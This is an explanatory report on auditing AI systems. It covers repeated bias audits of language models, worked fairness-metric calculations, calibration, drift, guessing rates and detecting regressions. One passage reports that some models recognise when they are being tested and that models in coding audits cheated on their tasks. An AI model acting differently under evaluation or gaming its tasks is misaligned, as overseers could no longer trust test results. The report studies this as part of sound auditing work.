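An audit describes a system on the day of the test. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and lets them rely on the result for up to a year. To see whether a result stays true for that long, Facchini ran the venture-investment audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

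Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and by the same route. The table shows how much more money, on average, each model gave founders from elite universities, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

| Company | Model in September 2025 | Extra for elite founders | A year later | Extra from the successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
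| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | €16,950 | Still available, now €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | €32,141 | Shut down | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | €31,421 | Withdrawn by the company hosting it | €75,055 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | Retired | €19,691 |

Every model favoured elite founders in every round, so a 2025 audit that reported only the direction of this bias would still have been correct in 2026. But GPT-4.1's overall pattern of preferences changed between the two years, even though it received the same prompts. Chance would produce a change that large about once in 200 tests. A preference for French names over white American ones disappeared. No single change passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 names as the sample, so the evidence that something changed is stronger than the evidence that any particular preference did.

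Change can also happen faster than this. Five weeks after the second round, GPT-4.1 showed no detectable difference, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders significantly more than before.

Repeating an old audit on a new model can mislead. DeepSeek's previous model favored elite founders mainly by giving them more money, while its new model did so mainly by funding them more often. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in money among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who measured only the amounts would have reported a big improvement.

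A company that uses one of these models may not know when the model has changed. The providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In both cases where Facchini could compare the policy with what happened, the provider had promised six months' notice and gave three. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog but not in the model's responses. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a model changes. This would work only if providers had to announce the changes.

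### Whether the test resembles real use

Auditors often test a model through its developer interface, which lets them send thousands of questions automatically. The model accessed this way may lack instructions, web search or safeguards that the public version has.

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI products answered voters' questions. The test covered 151,872 answers (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, the US broadcaster NPR reported (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). For Claude, the share was one in three. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive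 because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on Claude's website.

If that is right, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate. The objection is still reasonable in principle, and companies have made it before. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesman called the findings of a similar test "meaningless" because the test didn't exactly reproduce what users experience. The companies could help settle such disputes by putting the same questions to both versions and publishing the results.

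A company's own tests may also measure something different. Anthropic has tested Claude on 600 election-related prompts, half of them harmful requests and half legitimate ones. Two Claude models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of them. The tests measured whether Claude refused to write misinformation and helped with ordinary campaign work, so a model could get a perfect score and still give voters the wrong registration deadline.

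Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on for coding agents that deals with part of this problem by running the audit inside the real product software, with its instructions and tools.

Realism also matters because some models can recognise when they are being tested. Petri 2.0 included rewritten scenarios and a filter that rejected implausible messages from the auditor. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. They also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed them, which made those audits less informative.

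In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real code, instructions and tool descriptions. The score for how well the audits passed as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits may not have been badly misleading. The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model detected that it was being evaluated, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

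### Auditors' access to data

An auditor can invent the inputs for a matched-pair test, but needs real records to find out how a system has treated actual groups of people. Even when a company gives outsiders these records, it may first remove or alter some of the data to protect privacy.

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one that predicted reoffending and one that predicted healthcare coverage. The auditor had to estimate how much the models' results differed between groups, which is among the simplest tasks in the field. In different versions, the auditor received summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Removing or anonymising parts of the individual records could make the auditor's estimates much less accurate.

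For example, suppose a lender refuses 30% of applicants from one group and 10% from another group of the same size. To protect privacy, it randomly switches the recorded group of one applicant in five. The refusal rates in the altered data will be about 26% and 14%, so a real gap of 20 percentage points looks like 12. This error arises without anyone lying to the auditor, and collecting more records of the same kind would not correct it.

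Summary statistics can be safer and more accurate. A company can count the model's right and wrong decisions for each group and add a little random noise to the totals, which protects individuals and hardly affects the results for large groups. But the auditor has to trust the company's counts and cannot check a group that the company did not count separately.

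## What do fairness metrics show, and what do they miss?

A fairness metric compares how a system treats different groups of people. It can expose a gap that nobody would notice by reading individual decisions, such as a loan model that rejects qualified applicants from one group twice as often as those from another. But each metric measures only one kind of gap, so a model that does well on one metric can do badly on another.

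### A worked example

Suppose a lender tests its model on 1,000 past applicants and knows which were qualified, meaning they would repay a loan. Group A has 800 applicants, 400 of them qualified. The model approves 320 of the qualified applicants and 40 of the unqualified ones. Group B has 200 applicants, 60 of them qualified. The model approves 36 of the qualified applicants and 14 of the unqualified ones.

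| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions / all applicants | 680/800 = 85% | 162/200 = 81% |
| Selection rate | Approvals / all applicants | 360/800 = 45% | 50/200 = 25% |
| True positive rate | Qualified people approved / all qualified people | 320/400 = 80% | 36/60 = 60% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified people approved / all unqualified people | 40/400 = 10% | 14/140 = 10% |
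| Precision | Qualified people approved / all approvals | 320/360 = 89% | 36/50 = 72% |

The model is right about 842 of the 1,000 applicants, so its overall accuracy is 84.2%. Its accuracy differs by only four points between the two groups, a gap that few teams would worry about.

The selection rates look much worse. Demographic parity requires them to be equal, and here they are 45% and 25%. To get the impact ratio, the team divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group: 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, applies a "four-fifths rule" to this ratio. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain that a hiring process has adverse impact on a group if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is also statistically significant. The test for significance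 divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce:

z = (0.45 − 0.25) / √(0.41 × 0.59 × (1/800 + 1/200)) ≈ 5.1

The approval rate for both groups together is 0.41, and a z of 1.96 or more is significant. A hiring tool with these numbers would fail both tests. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits for hiring tools, and these audits use the same ratio.

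Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. Here the model refuses 40% of qualified people in group B and 20% of those in group A, a gap of 20 percentage points.

The false positive rates, however, are identical. A lender that cares mostly about bad loans might compute only this metric and conclude the model is fair. Precision could be even more misleading, because 28% of the people the model approves in group B would default, against 11% in group A. A manager who saw only those figures might think the model was too generous to group B and make it stricter, which would probably turn away even more of the group's qualified applicants.

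A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can compute only selection rates and precision from its own records. To compute the other metrics, it needs outside information about those people or has to approve some of them as an experiment.

### Why a model can't pass every metric

Some of the metrics conflict because half of group A is qualified but only 30% of group B is. If the lender closes the gap in true positive rates, so that the model approves 80% of qualified people in both groups, and leaves the false positive rates at 10%, the model approves 62 people in group B, or 31%. The impact ratio rises to 0.69, which still fails the four-fifths rule, and group B's precision, at 77%, is still lower than group A's.

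Even a perfect model would fall short of the 0.8 threshold, because it would approve exactly the qualified people, 50% of group A and 30% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.60. To reach 0.8 while still approving 50% of group A, the lender would have to approve 80 people in group B, which has only 60 qualified applicants. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that a gap on one metric may therefore come from a team's decision to close a gap on another.

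So someone has to decide which gap matters most. One reason to choose equal opportunity for loans is that it protects people who would repay. But Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, object that it takes the ability to repay as given. If employers discriminate against people with disabilities, fewer people with disabilities will be able to repay, and a lender could satisfy equal opportunity while carrying that unfairness into its loan decisions. Demographic parity would reveal the difference in approval rates, but it can require equal rates even where groups differ for good reasons.

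The choice of metric also affects what practitioners conclude. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose one of three models for catching toxic comments. They first saw overall accuracy, then accuracy on comments that mentioned particular groups, and then how each model's answer changed when a word such as "gay" replaced "young" in a sentence. They chose again after each step, and the metrics they saw affected which models they considered fair. The person who chooses the metrics on a team's dashboard may therefore unintentionally influence which model the team considers fair.

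People affected by a model's decisions may want different metrics from the ones experts choose. In Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, 18 people with no AI training devised their own tests for a credit-rating model. One participant's metric was the true positive rate among foreign workers who had been late with payments. An expert who chose "gender" and "demographic parity" from a menu would not compute that. The sample was small and recruited through a university, so the study can't show what most borrowers want. It does show that people without AI training can turn a vague idea of fairness into something a team could calculate, at least with a researcher's help.

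### Small groups

Now suppose the lender had tested only a quarter as many people, in the same proportions. The test set would contain 100 qualified people from group A, 80 of them approved, and 15 from group B, nine of them approved. The gap in true positive rates is still 20 points, but the usual approximation for its 95% confidence interval gives:

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 15) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.26

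The interval runs from −6 to 46 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap more than twice as large as the estimate. The original test set of 1,000 gives a range of 7 to 33 points, which is enough to establish that there is a gap but not to determine its size.

Smaller gaps take much more data to detect. If the real rates were 80% and 75%, the lender would need about 5,400 applicants in these proportions to have even a 50% chance of getting an interval for the gap that excludes zero. When a team reports "no significant difference" for a small group, it has often tested too few people to detect one.

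### Designing a disaggregated evaluation

Disaggregated evaluation means computing the same metric separately for each group. The arithmetic is simple, but Barocas and colleagues describe a long series of choices that a team has to make first.

A team should first decide whether its evaluation is exploratory or confirmatory. An exploratory evaluation looks for gaps worth investigating. A confirmatory one starts with a specific hypothesis and has to rule out other explanations. When NIST tested face-recognition systems, the systems failed to match two photos of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. But the time between the two photos also differed between groups, and that might have caused the gap. Barocas and colleagues think most well-known evaluations are really exploratory, because confirmation is so hard.

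The team can deal with factors like this in several ways. It can test on data that resemble real use, so any gap it finds is probably one that users will experience, though the cause may remain unclear. It can hold a factor constant, for instance by photographing everyone in good light. This makes the comparison cleaner but can hide a fault, since poor light worsens face detection particularly for people with darker skin. Or it can test everyone under a range of conditions, which is the most informative option and usually the most expensive.

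The team also has to choose which part of the system to test. A system can identify a face only after detecting it, so a test that uses only detected faces will miss any group whose faces the system fails to detect. Testing the whole system avoids this, but makes it harder to tell which part caused an error.

The team then needs data. Gender Shades, a well-known evaluation of this kind, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Its two researchers found that women with darker skin made up 7.4% of one existing collection of faces and 4.4% of another, so they built their own. They used the official portraits of members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which had fairly constant lighting and pose. However, nobody in the collection had agreed to take part, and the researchers had to label the pictures themselves.

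The way a team reports its results can make a disparity harder to see. If a system recognises 99% of women and 90% of non-binary people, both numbers sound high. If the team reports failure rates of 1% and 10% instead, it is obvious that the system fails ten times as often for non-binary people.

### What practitioners find hard

Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, watched teams try to design such evaluations. They recruited 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, interviewed a manager on each team, then led two 90-minute workshops with the seven teams that continued. The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged the teams to keep working on their plans in between, but none did. The participants were volunteers, some of whom the researchers had found on message boards about AI fairness, so the average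 team would probably have done no better.

Some teams had an obvious metric, such as the word error rate in speech recognition, which is the share of words the system gets wrong. Most teams did not. One team that built a text-prediction product normally judged it by how often users accepted its suggestions. But a user may accept a bad suggestion or ignore a good one, and acceptance is a poor measure of whether a suggestion was offensive, so the team invented a metric for how catastrophic the failures were. Other teams invented metrics and then couldn't agree on whether to use them.

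Disputes about metrics were often disputes about what the product was for. One team made a fraud detector for companies that transfer money. The fraud auditors wanted it to be strict, while the business side didn't want it to label nearly every client a fraudster. One participant recalled that the disagreement "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually let its customers, the transfer companies, define the best metric. Nobody consulted the people who would be hurt if the system wrongly blocked their transactions.

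Teams also struggled to choose which groups to test. They wanted advice from experts and from people likely to be affected, but few had any regular way to get it, so they relied on their own experience. To choose among far more groups than they could test, they considered how severe the harm seemed, whether they already had data, how easily they could fix a problem, how bad the publicity would be, and which markets mattered to the business. Some of these reasons favour groups that need little help. One participant suggested British English because the team could fix it quickly, but a text-prediction system is unlikely to serve British English speakers worst.

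Company privacy rules kept several teams from using customers' personal details, so they considered asking colleagues to volunteer theirs for testing. One participant recognised that the test would then cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". Testing a product on people much like the team is a poor way to find the team's blind spots.

Practitioners said that managers wanted evidence of unfairness before they would pay for an evaluation, but teams needed the evaluation to get that evidence. This may be one reason few teams had fairness metrics when Holstein and colleagues surveyed practitioners in 2019.

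### Missing, guessed and overlapping groups

All the metrics in the loan example require the lender to know who belongs to group B. Lenders often lack this information because privacy rules may forbid collecting it or people may prefer not to give it.

A common workaround is to guess people's race or gender, for instance from their names, addresses or photographs. Barocas and colleagues warn that the guesses can be wrong and that people may object to having a race or gender assigned to them. Wrong guesses also distort the results. Random errors make a real gap look smaller, as with the lender that scrambles its records to protect privacy, but errors in guesses based on addresses are unlikely to be random.

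Suppose the model approves 36 of the 60 qualified people in group B, but the lender's guesses identify only the 30 who live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to group B, and put the other 30 in group A. The measured gap then depends on how the 36 approvals are split between those two sets of 30, even though the model's decisions about each group are the same. If the model approved 12 of the 30 identified, group B's true positive rate appears to be 40%. Group A's rate stays at 80%, so the measured gap is 40 points, twice the real one. If the model instead approved 24 of the 30 identified, group B's rate appears to be 80% and group A's 77%, and the lender would conclude that the model slightly favours group B.

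Overlapping groups can hide a gap even when the records are perfect. Imagine a different model and 400 qualified applicants, with 100 in each cell of this table:

| Approved, out of 100 | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 70 | 80% |
| Group B | 70 | 90 | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Fairness metrics that compare groups on one attribute at a time can miss gaps between subgroups. For example, a model could refuse 30% of the qualified women in group B and only 10% of those in group A, yet show no gap between women and men or between the two groups overall. Gender Shades found a less extreme case, in which error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for all women or all people with darker skin.

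The remedy is to test the combinations too, but the number of people in each one shrinks quickly. If the lender in the first example divided its 60 qualified people from group B by sex and three age bands, each cell would have about ten people. Testing more cells also makes it more likely that one will look unfair by chance. With 40 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, a perfectly fair model would produce about two false alarms.

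### An accurate model of the wrong thing

All these metrics except the selection rate compare the model's decisions with the answers labelled as correct. If those labels are unfair, a model can match them closely and still treat people badly.

American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex health needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to it because a large hospital gave them the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme.

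At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care and used it as a stand-in for need. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. The predictions were good by some measures of accuracy, and a team that only checked them against actual costs could have been satisfied.

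The four-fifths rule wouldn't have caught this either. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the patients above the cut-off, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. They were sicker on average and should have been selected even more often, but under the rule, the algorithm would have looked unfair to white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated an algorithm that treated equally sick patients equally, the Black share of patients above the cut-off rose to 46.5%.

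An equal-opportunity test would have helped only if the team had defined "qualified" by illness, because with high-cost patients as the qualified group, the test would have repeated the algorithm's mistake. A comparison with the number of illnesses in the patients' records, which the algorithm was not designed to predict, exposed the fault. Many teams could do something similar without sophisticated statistics if they ask what their label leaves out and have a second measure to compare it with.

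### A fair average and unfair jobs

Bommasani and colleagues studied a different failure, in which the formula was right but people applied it to the wrong set of decisions. The company pymetrics screened job applicants using online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in pymetrics's database. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers were likely to reject the rest without looking at them.

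The researchers obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similarly reassuring result.

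The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues computed the ratio for each position. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test, 10.6% had adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black people (39,986) went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of 883 positions and 14.7% of applications. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone through. The researchers corrected for the chance that some positions would look biased by luck across hundreds of tests. Without this correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants.

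Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains how pooling can hide this. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 Black applicants and 42 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for finance jobs. The impact ratio for finance is 0.6, but the ratio for both jobs combined is 0.87, so an auditor who pools them would pass the tool.

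The city's guidance on Local Law 144 lets a vendor collect data from several employers and give it to one auditor, and its sample calculation appears to merge all of it. An auditor who followed that example could report a good ratio for a tool that discriminates in particular jobs. Bommasani and colleagues also cite research that found the law had limited effect because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it covers them. An employer that accepts a vendor's pooled result may still be taking a legal risk. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says that the hiring firm bears the legal risk.

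Pymetrics had tried to prevent this by removing bias from every model before using it, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that it did so for the seven models they inspected. Stanford University (2026) reported in June that the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. One possibility is that the applicants for a given job differed from the people on whom pymetrics had checked the model. If so, testing on the original data would not have revealed the problem.

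The researchers also checked how often the models rejected the same person for every position, a harm that no single employer could have measured. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models rejected about 42% of applications overall, so if each decision were independent, about 3% of these applicants would have been rejected all four times. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, which did not all rely on one vendor, and the rate of universal rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, which partly explains the higher rate among its applicants, since one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. But some applicants may have been weaker, which would also lead to repeated rejection, and the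 researchers had no separate measure of ability to rule this out.

For the same reason, Bommasani and colleagues could compute selection rates but not true positive rates. Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation but does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law. The data come from one vendor with an unusual method, and about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers expect that the missing data led them to undercount, since they had to exclude positions where too few people stated their race. They surely undercounted the people affected, but the effect on the share of biased positions is less clear, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. They also worry that their findings will discourage vendors from collecting or sharing such data, since a company with no record of applicants' race cannot compute a ratio that might embarrass it.

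### Why teams should still use them

Despite all this, faults often get fixed because of metrics. A gap of 20 points across 460 qualified applicants is harder to dismiss as bad luck than a complaint about one refusal. In the workshops run by Madaio and colleagues, one manager's "dream state" was to have examples of teams that had measured a gap and then closed it, to show to the people who controlled the budget.

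Measuring a disparity can prompt a company to reduce it when an anecdote probably would not. Follow-up research on Gender Shades found that the companies responsible for the three systems addressed the gaps, according to Barocas and colleagues. The health researchers took their results to the algorithm's manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers and the manufacturer then worked together on a version that predicted illness as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

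Metrics also let a team track a known gap between versions of a model, whose bias can change with each update. Small groups make such comparisons less reliable. If the lender retrained its model and tested it on 1,000 new applicants, a fall in the gap from 20 points to 10 could easily be chance, because few of them would be qualified applicants from group B. The lender would learn more by running both versions on the original 1,000 applicants. It could then see which of the 24 qualified applicants in group B refused by the old model would now get a loan, and whether the new model refused any of the 36 the old one had approved.

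## What do reliability metrics show, and why can a model get worse without moving them?

A reliability metric measures how well a system does its job, such as how often it answers correctly or how much worse it performs when its inputs are messy. Most of these metrics are averages, so a new model version can become much worse at one kind of task while its overall score holds steady or rises. OpenAI's recent GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, gained two points on the main index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. But it lost 14 points on one test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

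### Calibration

Many models attach a confidence to each answer. A lender's model, for example, might give an applicant a 90% chance of repaying. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the applicants given a 90% chance should repay.

The usual summary is expected calibration error. The team groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence, of which 78% are right, and 400 with 60% confidence, of which 58% are right:

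error = (600/1,000) × |0.90 − 0.78| + (400/1,000) × |0.60 − 0.58| = 0.072 + 0.008 = 0.08

Nearly all of the error comes from the confident answers. A team that lets those answers through without review would expect about 60 mistakes among the 600 and get 132.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. The model in the example is right 700 times out of 1,000. Suppose the next version gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 600 times. Its calibration error is zero, but it makes 100 more mistakes, and its confidence scores no longer help users decide which answers to check.

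Errors can also cancel within a group. The 400 answers with 60% confidence might consist of 200 about billing, of which 80% are right, and 200 about refunds, of which 36% are right. Overall, 58% are right, so the model looks well calibrated even though it is far too confident about refunds. Small groups can also show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives only 20 answers at 90% confidence, its accuracy on them will typically differ from 90% by about five points.

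### Robustness and drift

Wang and colleagues define robustness as a model's ability to give reliable and harmless results on new or noisy data and to withstand inputs altered to fool it. Twelve of their 15 interviewees rated its importance 4 or 5 out of 5.

To test a model's robustness, a team takes cases with known answers and changes them in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos to a question or blurring a photograph. The team then runs the model on the original and changed cases. Suppose a chatbot answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 800 after testers add typos. Accuracy falls by only five percentage points, but if 90 answers went from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the typos changed 130 results. Counting the changed results is a better guide to how fragile the model is than the fall in accuracy.

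Robustness tests cover only the alterations that somebody chose. Wang and colleagues interviewed an engineer who trains a fake-document detector on rotated, rescaled and recompressed images. A test that used the same three alterations would mostly measure how well the detector handles alterations it was trained on, and would give little indication of whether it could catch a new forgery technique.

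Drift measures compare the data a system receives now with the data it received earlier. One that lenders often use is the population stability index. Suppose that 30% of applicants were in the lowest of three income bands when the lender built its model, 50% in the middle and 20% in the highest, and that the shares are now 20%, 45% and 35%. For each band, the lender multiplies the change in the share by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one, and then adds up the results:

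index = (−0.10 × ln 0.67) + (−0.05 × ln 0.90) + (0.15 × ln 1.75) ≈ 0.13

A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.1 as worth a look and anything above 0.25 as a major change.

These measures are useful because they don't need correct answers, which a lender may wait years for. They can flag a new mix of applicants, a broken data feed that leaves a field blank, or a jump in the approval rate from week to week. An applied scientist in online advertising told Wang and colleagues that waiting for performance to fall before retraining a model is "too late".

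But some drift is harmless, which is one reason some of the engineers in that study skip drift detection. A more serious problem is that a model can get worse while the index stays near zero. If a large local employer closes, for example, the same kinds of people may go on applying for loans and receiving the same scores, but fewer of them will repay. The inputs and outputs look normal, so the lender will see the problem only when borrowers miss payments.

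### Accuracy and guessing

Accuracy counts a wrong answer and an "I don't know" as equally bad. Suppose a chatbot answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and declines to answer the other 400. The next version guesses on those 400 and gets 40 right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, but users now receive 360 false answers instead of none.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that separates the two. Its original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, where they work, uses it to compute what it calls a hallucination rate:

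guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

So the rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. In the example, it rises from 0% to 100%. The table combines the November figures with those from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Company | Reported in 2026 | Guessing rate |
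|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's overall index, but its guessing rate was also nine points higher. A team that chose its model by the index alone would have upgraded without noticing the increase in guessing.

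Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 54. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48. Given its guessing rate, that means it answered about 65% correctly. So Opus 5.5 probably knew more, but it gave wrong answers to about 17% of all the questions, compared with about 5% for Carbon. Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

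The guessing rate can also mislead if a team reads it alone. A model that declined every question would have a perfect 0%. On the live page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67), which together imply that it guesses wrongly on more than half of the 21% of questions it doesn't get right. The test measures knowledge stored in the model, so a product that searches the web may make fewer errors.

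Scores can change when no model has changed. Most models' net scores fell after the company removed questions that had become too easy, so comparing old scores with new ones would have wrongly suggested that those models had got worse. The company also checked whether models might have memorised the questions it publishes. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign of memorisation.

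Models have improved a lot on this test. When the test launched, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

### How many cases it takes to notice a regression

Suppose a chatbot succeeds on 80% of requests, and an update lowers this to 77%. The team tests each version on a separate sample. It wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The number of independent cases it needs for each version is roughly

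n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23] / (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,900

The first bracket contains the standard values for those two requirements, and the second reflects how much results vary by chance. With only 300 cases per version, the team would miss the regression about six times out of seven.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small change in the average takes a very large number of test cases. Suppose instead that the update halves the success rate, but only for the 2% of requests in one language. Success on those requests falls from 80% to 40%. The overall rate falls by only 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 points, and the team would need about 40,000 cases per version to detect it. If the product handles a million requests a day, 8,000 more of them now fail every day.

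As with the lender's retrained model, the team can do much better by running both versions on the same requests. Some requests are harder than others, and with separate samples one version may get more of the hard ones by luck. With the same requests, this source of chance disappears, and only the requests on which the two versions get different results matter. How much this saves depends on how many other results the update changes:

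| How the team tests for the fault | Cases it needs, roughly |
|---|---|
| Separate samples of all requests | 40,000 per version |
| The same requests, if the update also flips 10% of other results, equally often in each direction | 13,000 |
| The same requests, if the update changes nothing else | 1,000 |
| Separate samples of requests in the affected language only | 20 per version |

A language model can succeed and then fail on the same request without any update, so the team should expect some results to flip between success and failure. The team can run the old version twice on the same requests to estimate how many.

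Repeated small losses are easy to miss even with a large test set. Suppose each of five updates lowers a system's score by one point. A team that compares each version only with the one before it, on separate samples of 3,000 cases, would have about a five-in-six chance of missing each loss. The system could end up five points worse without any comparison showing a significant difference. It would help to also compare each new version with a fixed older one, since that gap keeps growing.

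The method in the last row of the table takes by far the fewest resources, but it requires the team to know which requests to test. Teams often have no record of the feature that matters. For example, a company may store every request to its chatbot without labelling which ones contain sarcasm or a table of numbers.

### Searching for weak slices

Slice-discovery algorithms search for such groups automatically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding subsets where the model's average error exceeds its overall error by a chosen margin, and whose members have enough in common for a person to interpret the subset. The search uses cases the model did not train on, because models often fit their training data so well that few errors remain there.

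Several tools for tabular data borrow a data-mining technique that finds frequent combinations of values, as *VISLIX* (2025) describes. For loan applications, such a tool might start with single facts, such as "self-employed", "under 25" and "applied by phone", and drop the rare ones. It would then combine the rest and compute the model's error rate for each combination. Dropping rare facts early doesn't miss any common combinations, because a combination can't be more common than any of its parts.

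Photographs and free text have no columns to combine, so algorithms use a neural network to turn each case into a list of numbers, with similar cases getting similar lists. They then look for clusters with many errors. Domino, a well-known example, groups cases that resemble each other and that the model gets wrong in similar ways, then retrieves a phrase that fits each group.

A cluster is useful only if someone can work out what it means. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find its weak slices. Fifteen computer-science students with some background in machine learning each looked at 12 slices and described a group of photographs on which they thought the model did badly. For comparison, a third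 of the slices were random samples of the model's mistakes. The researchers then looked for more photographs that fit each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its usual level.

With Domino, 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random mistakes was statistically significant. So Domino helped, but more than a quarter of the weaknesses people thought they had found with it weren't there.

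The way these algorithms work makes such mistakes likely. For example, a model might miss 30% of stop signs in any weather, and its test set might include 100 photographs of stop signs in snow. An algorithm that looks for errors could gather the 30 snow photographs the model got wrong and leave out the 70 it got right. Anyone looking at that slice would blame the snow, and a company might spend months collecting winter photographs for no benefit.

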